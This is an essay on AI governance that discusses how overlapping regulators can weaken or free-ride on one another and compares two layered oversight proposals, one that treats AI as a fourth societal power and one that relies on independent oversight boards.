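One check can weaken another, as happened in US banking. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws, including laws against predatory lending. The regulator relied on fees from the banks it chartered, so it had a reason to make its charter attractive. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the mortgage crisis, though people still dispute how much the exemption contributed to the crisis.

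Trump's order could not repeal a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, while states had continued to legislate, as California did with SB 813. The Democratic majorities arriving in January are unlikely to override state laws without setting a federal standard, and Trump may veto a strict one, so the state laws could survive for some time.

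The effect of any federal override of state law would depend on its wording. A federal minimum would let states add stronger protections, while a federal maximum would forbid them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws about public nuisance and unfair competition, so it might survive an override limited to AI statutes, but a broader override could end such cases.

### When everyone assumes that someone else is looking

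Even when guardians do not obstruct one another, each may leave the checking to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose catching a fault in a model is worth $4 million to each of several agencies, and a proper check costs $1 million. A single agency would check. With several agencies, each would prefer another to pay, and in the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each checks only some of the time. With *n* agencies, the chance that nobody checks is (1/4) to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), which rises from 6 per cent with two agencies to 18 per cent with five.

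Legislators can avoid this by naming one agency that must act first and setting a deadline after which another may take over. The public-interest group's right to prosecute serves the same purpose. AI law often doesn't specify who must act first or when others may step in. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticizes governments for regulating AI through data protection, product safety, competition and security law without agreeing on who is responsible for what.

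### Two designs with several layers

Their own proposal treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, states and companies. They claim only that these systems now make decisions and influence behaviour on a scale that used to require an institution, not that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. Each of the four can check the others. For instance, people can refuse to use AI, states can ban it, and AI can act faster than regulators can respond.

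Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want two layers of government to manage this balance. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system, and official permission for AI to make decisions would expire unless renewed. Central bodies could demand evidence and would keep AI out of some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Authority would move between the layers as conditions changed. However, treating AI as a separate power could help a company blame its system for decisions its executives made, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave liability to later work.

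Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) proposes a layer of oversight outside companies and governments, made up of independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils. Its model is Meta's Oversight Board, whose 21 members can overrule the company on individual posts. The author, a founding member of the board, admits that Meta chose many of the first members, still provides all the board's funding and can ignore its general recommendations. The article therefore recommends an industry-wide fund and binding powers. It also proposes sending the board's findings to investors and advertisers, who could punish a company that ignored them.

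| | Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Just Security |
|---|---|---|
| What does it add? | A way to move authority as AI becomes more powerful | A forum independent of both company and state |
| Where does its power come from? | Legislation | Mostly the company's consent |
| What is its main weakness? | Committees may multiply while decisions stall | A company may refuse to give it power over important decisions |
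| What would show that it works? | A named body acts soon after a warning sign appears | A developer obeys a ruling that costs it a lot of money |

The board would choose its own members, which protects it from the company but does not settle who could remove them. Obeying a ruling on one Facebook post costs Meta very little, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that a developer would cancel a release worth billions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest watching market concentration, public trust and the number of new companies, but they do not set the levels at which someone would have to act. Those measures could also improve for reasons unrelated to the proposed design.

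A better test could use a lottery like Brazil's. There are too few frontier developers for this, but thousands of companies use AI to screen job applicants or decide on loans. A regulator could audit several hundred of them and draw lots to decide which findings to publish immediately and which to publish six months later. A second lottery could give a public-interest group the right to prosecute in half the cases. Researchers could then see whether publication and the right to prosecute achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, or whether each makes the other unnecessary.
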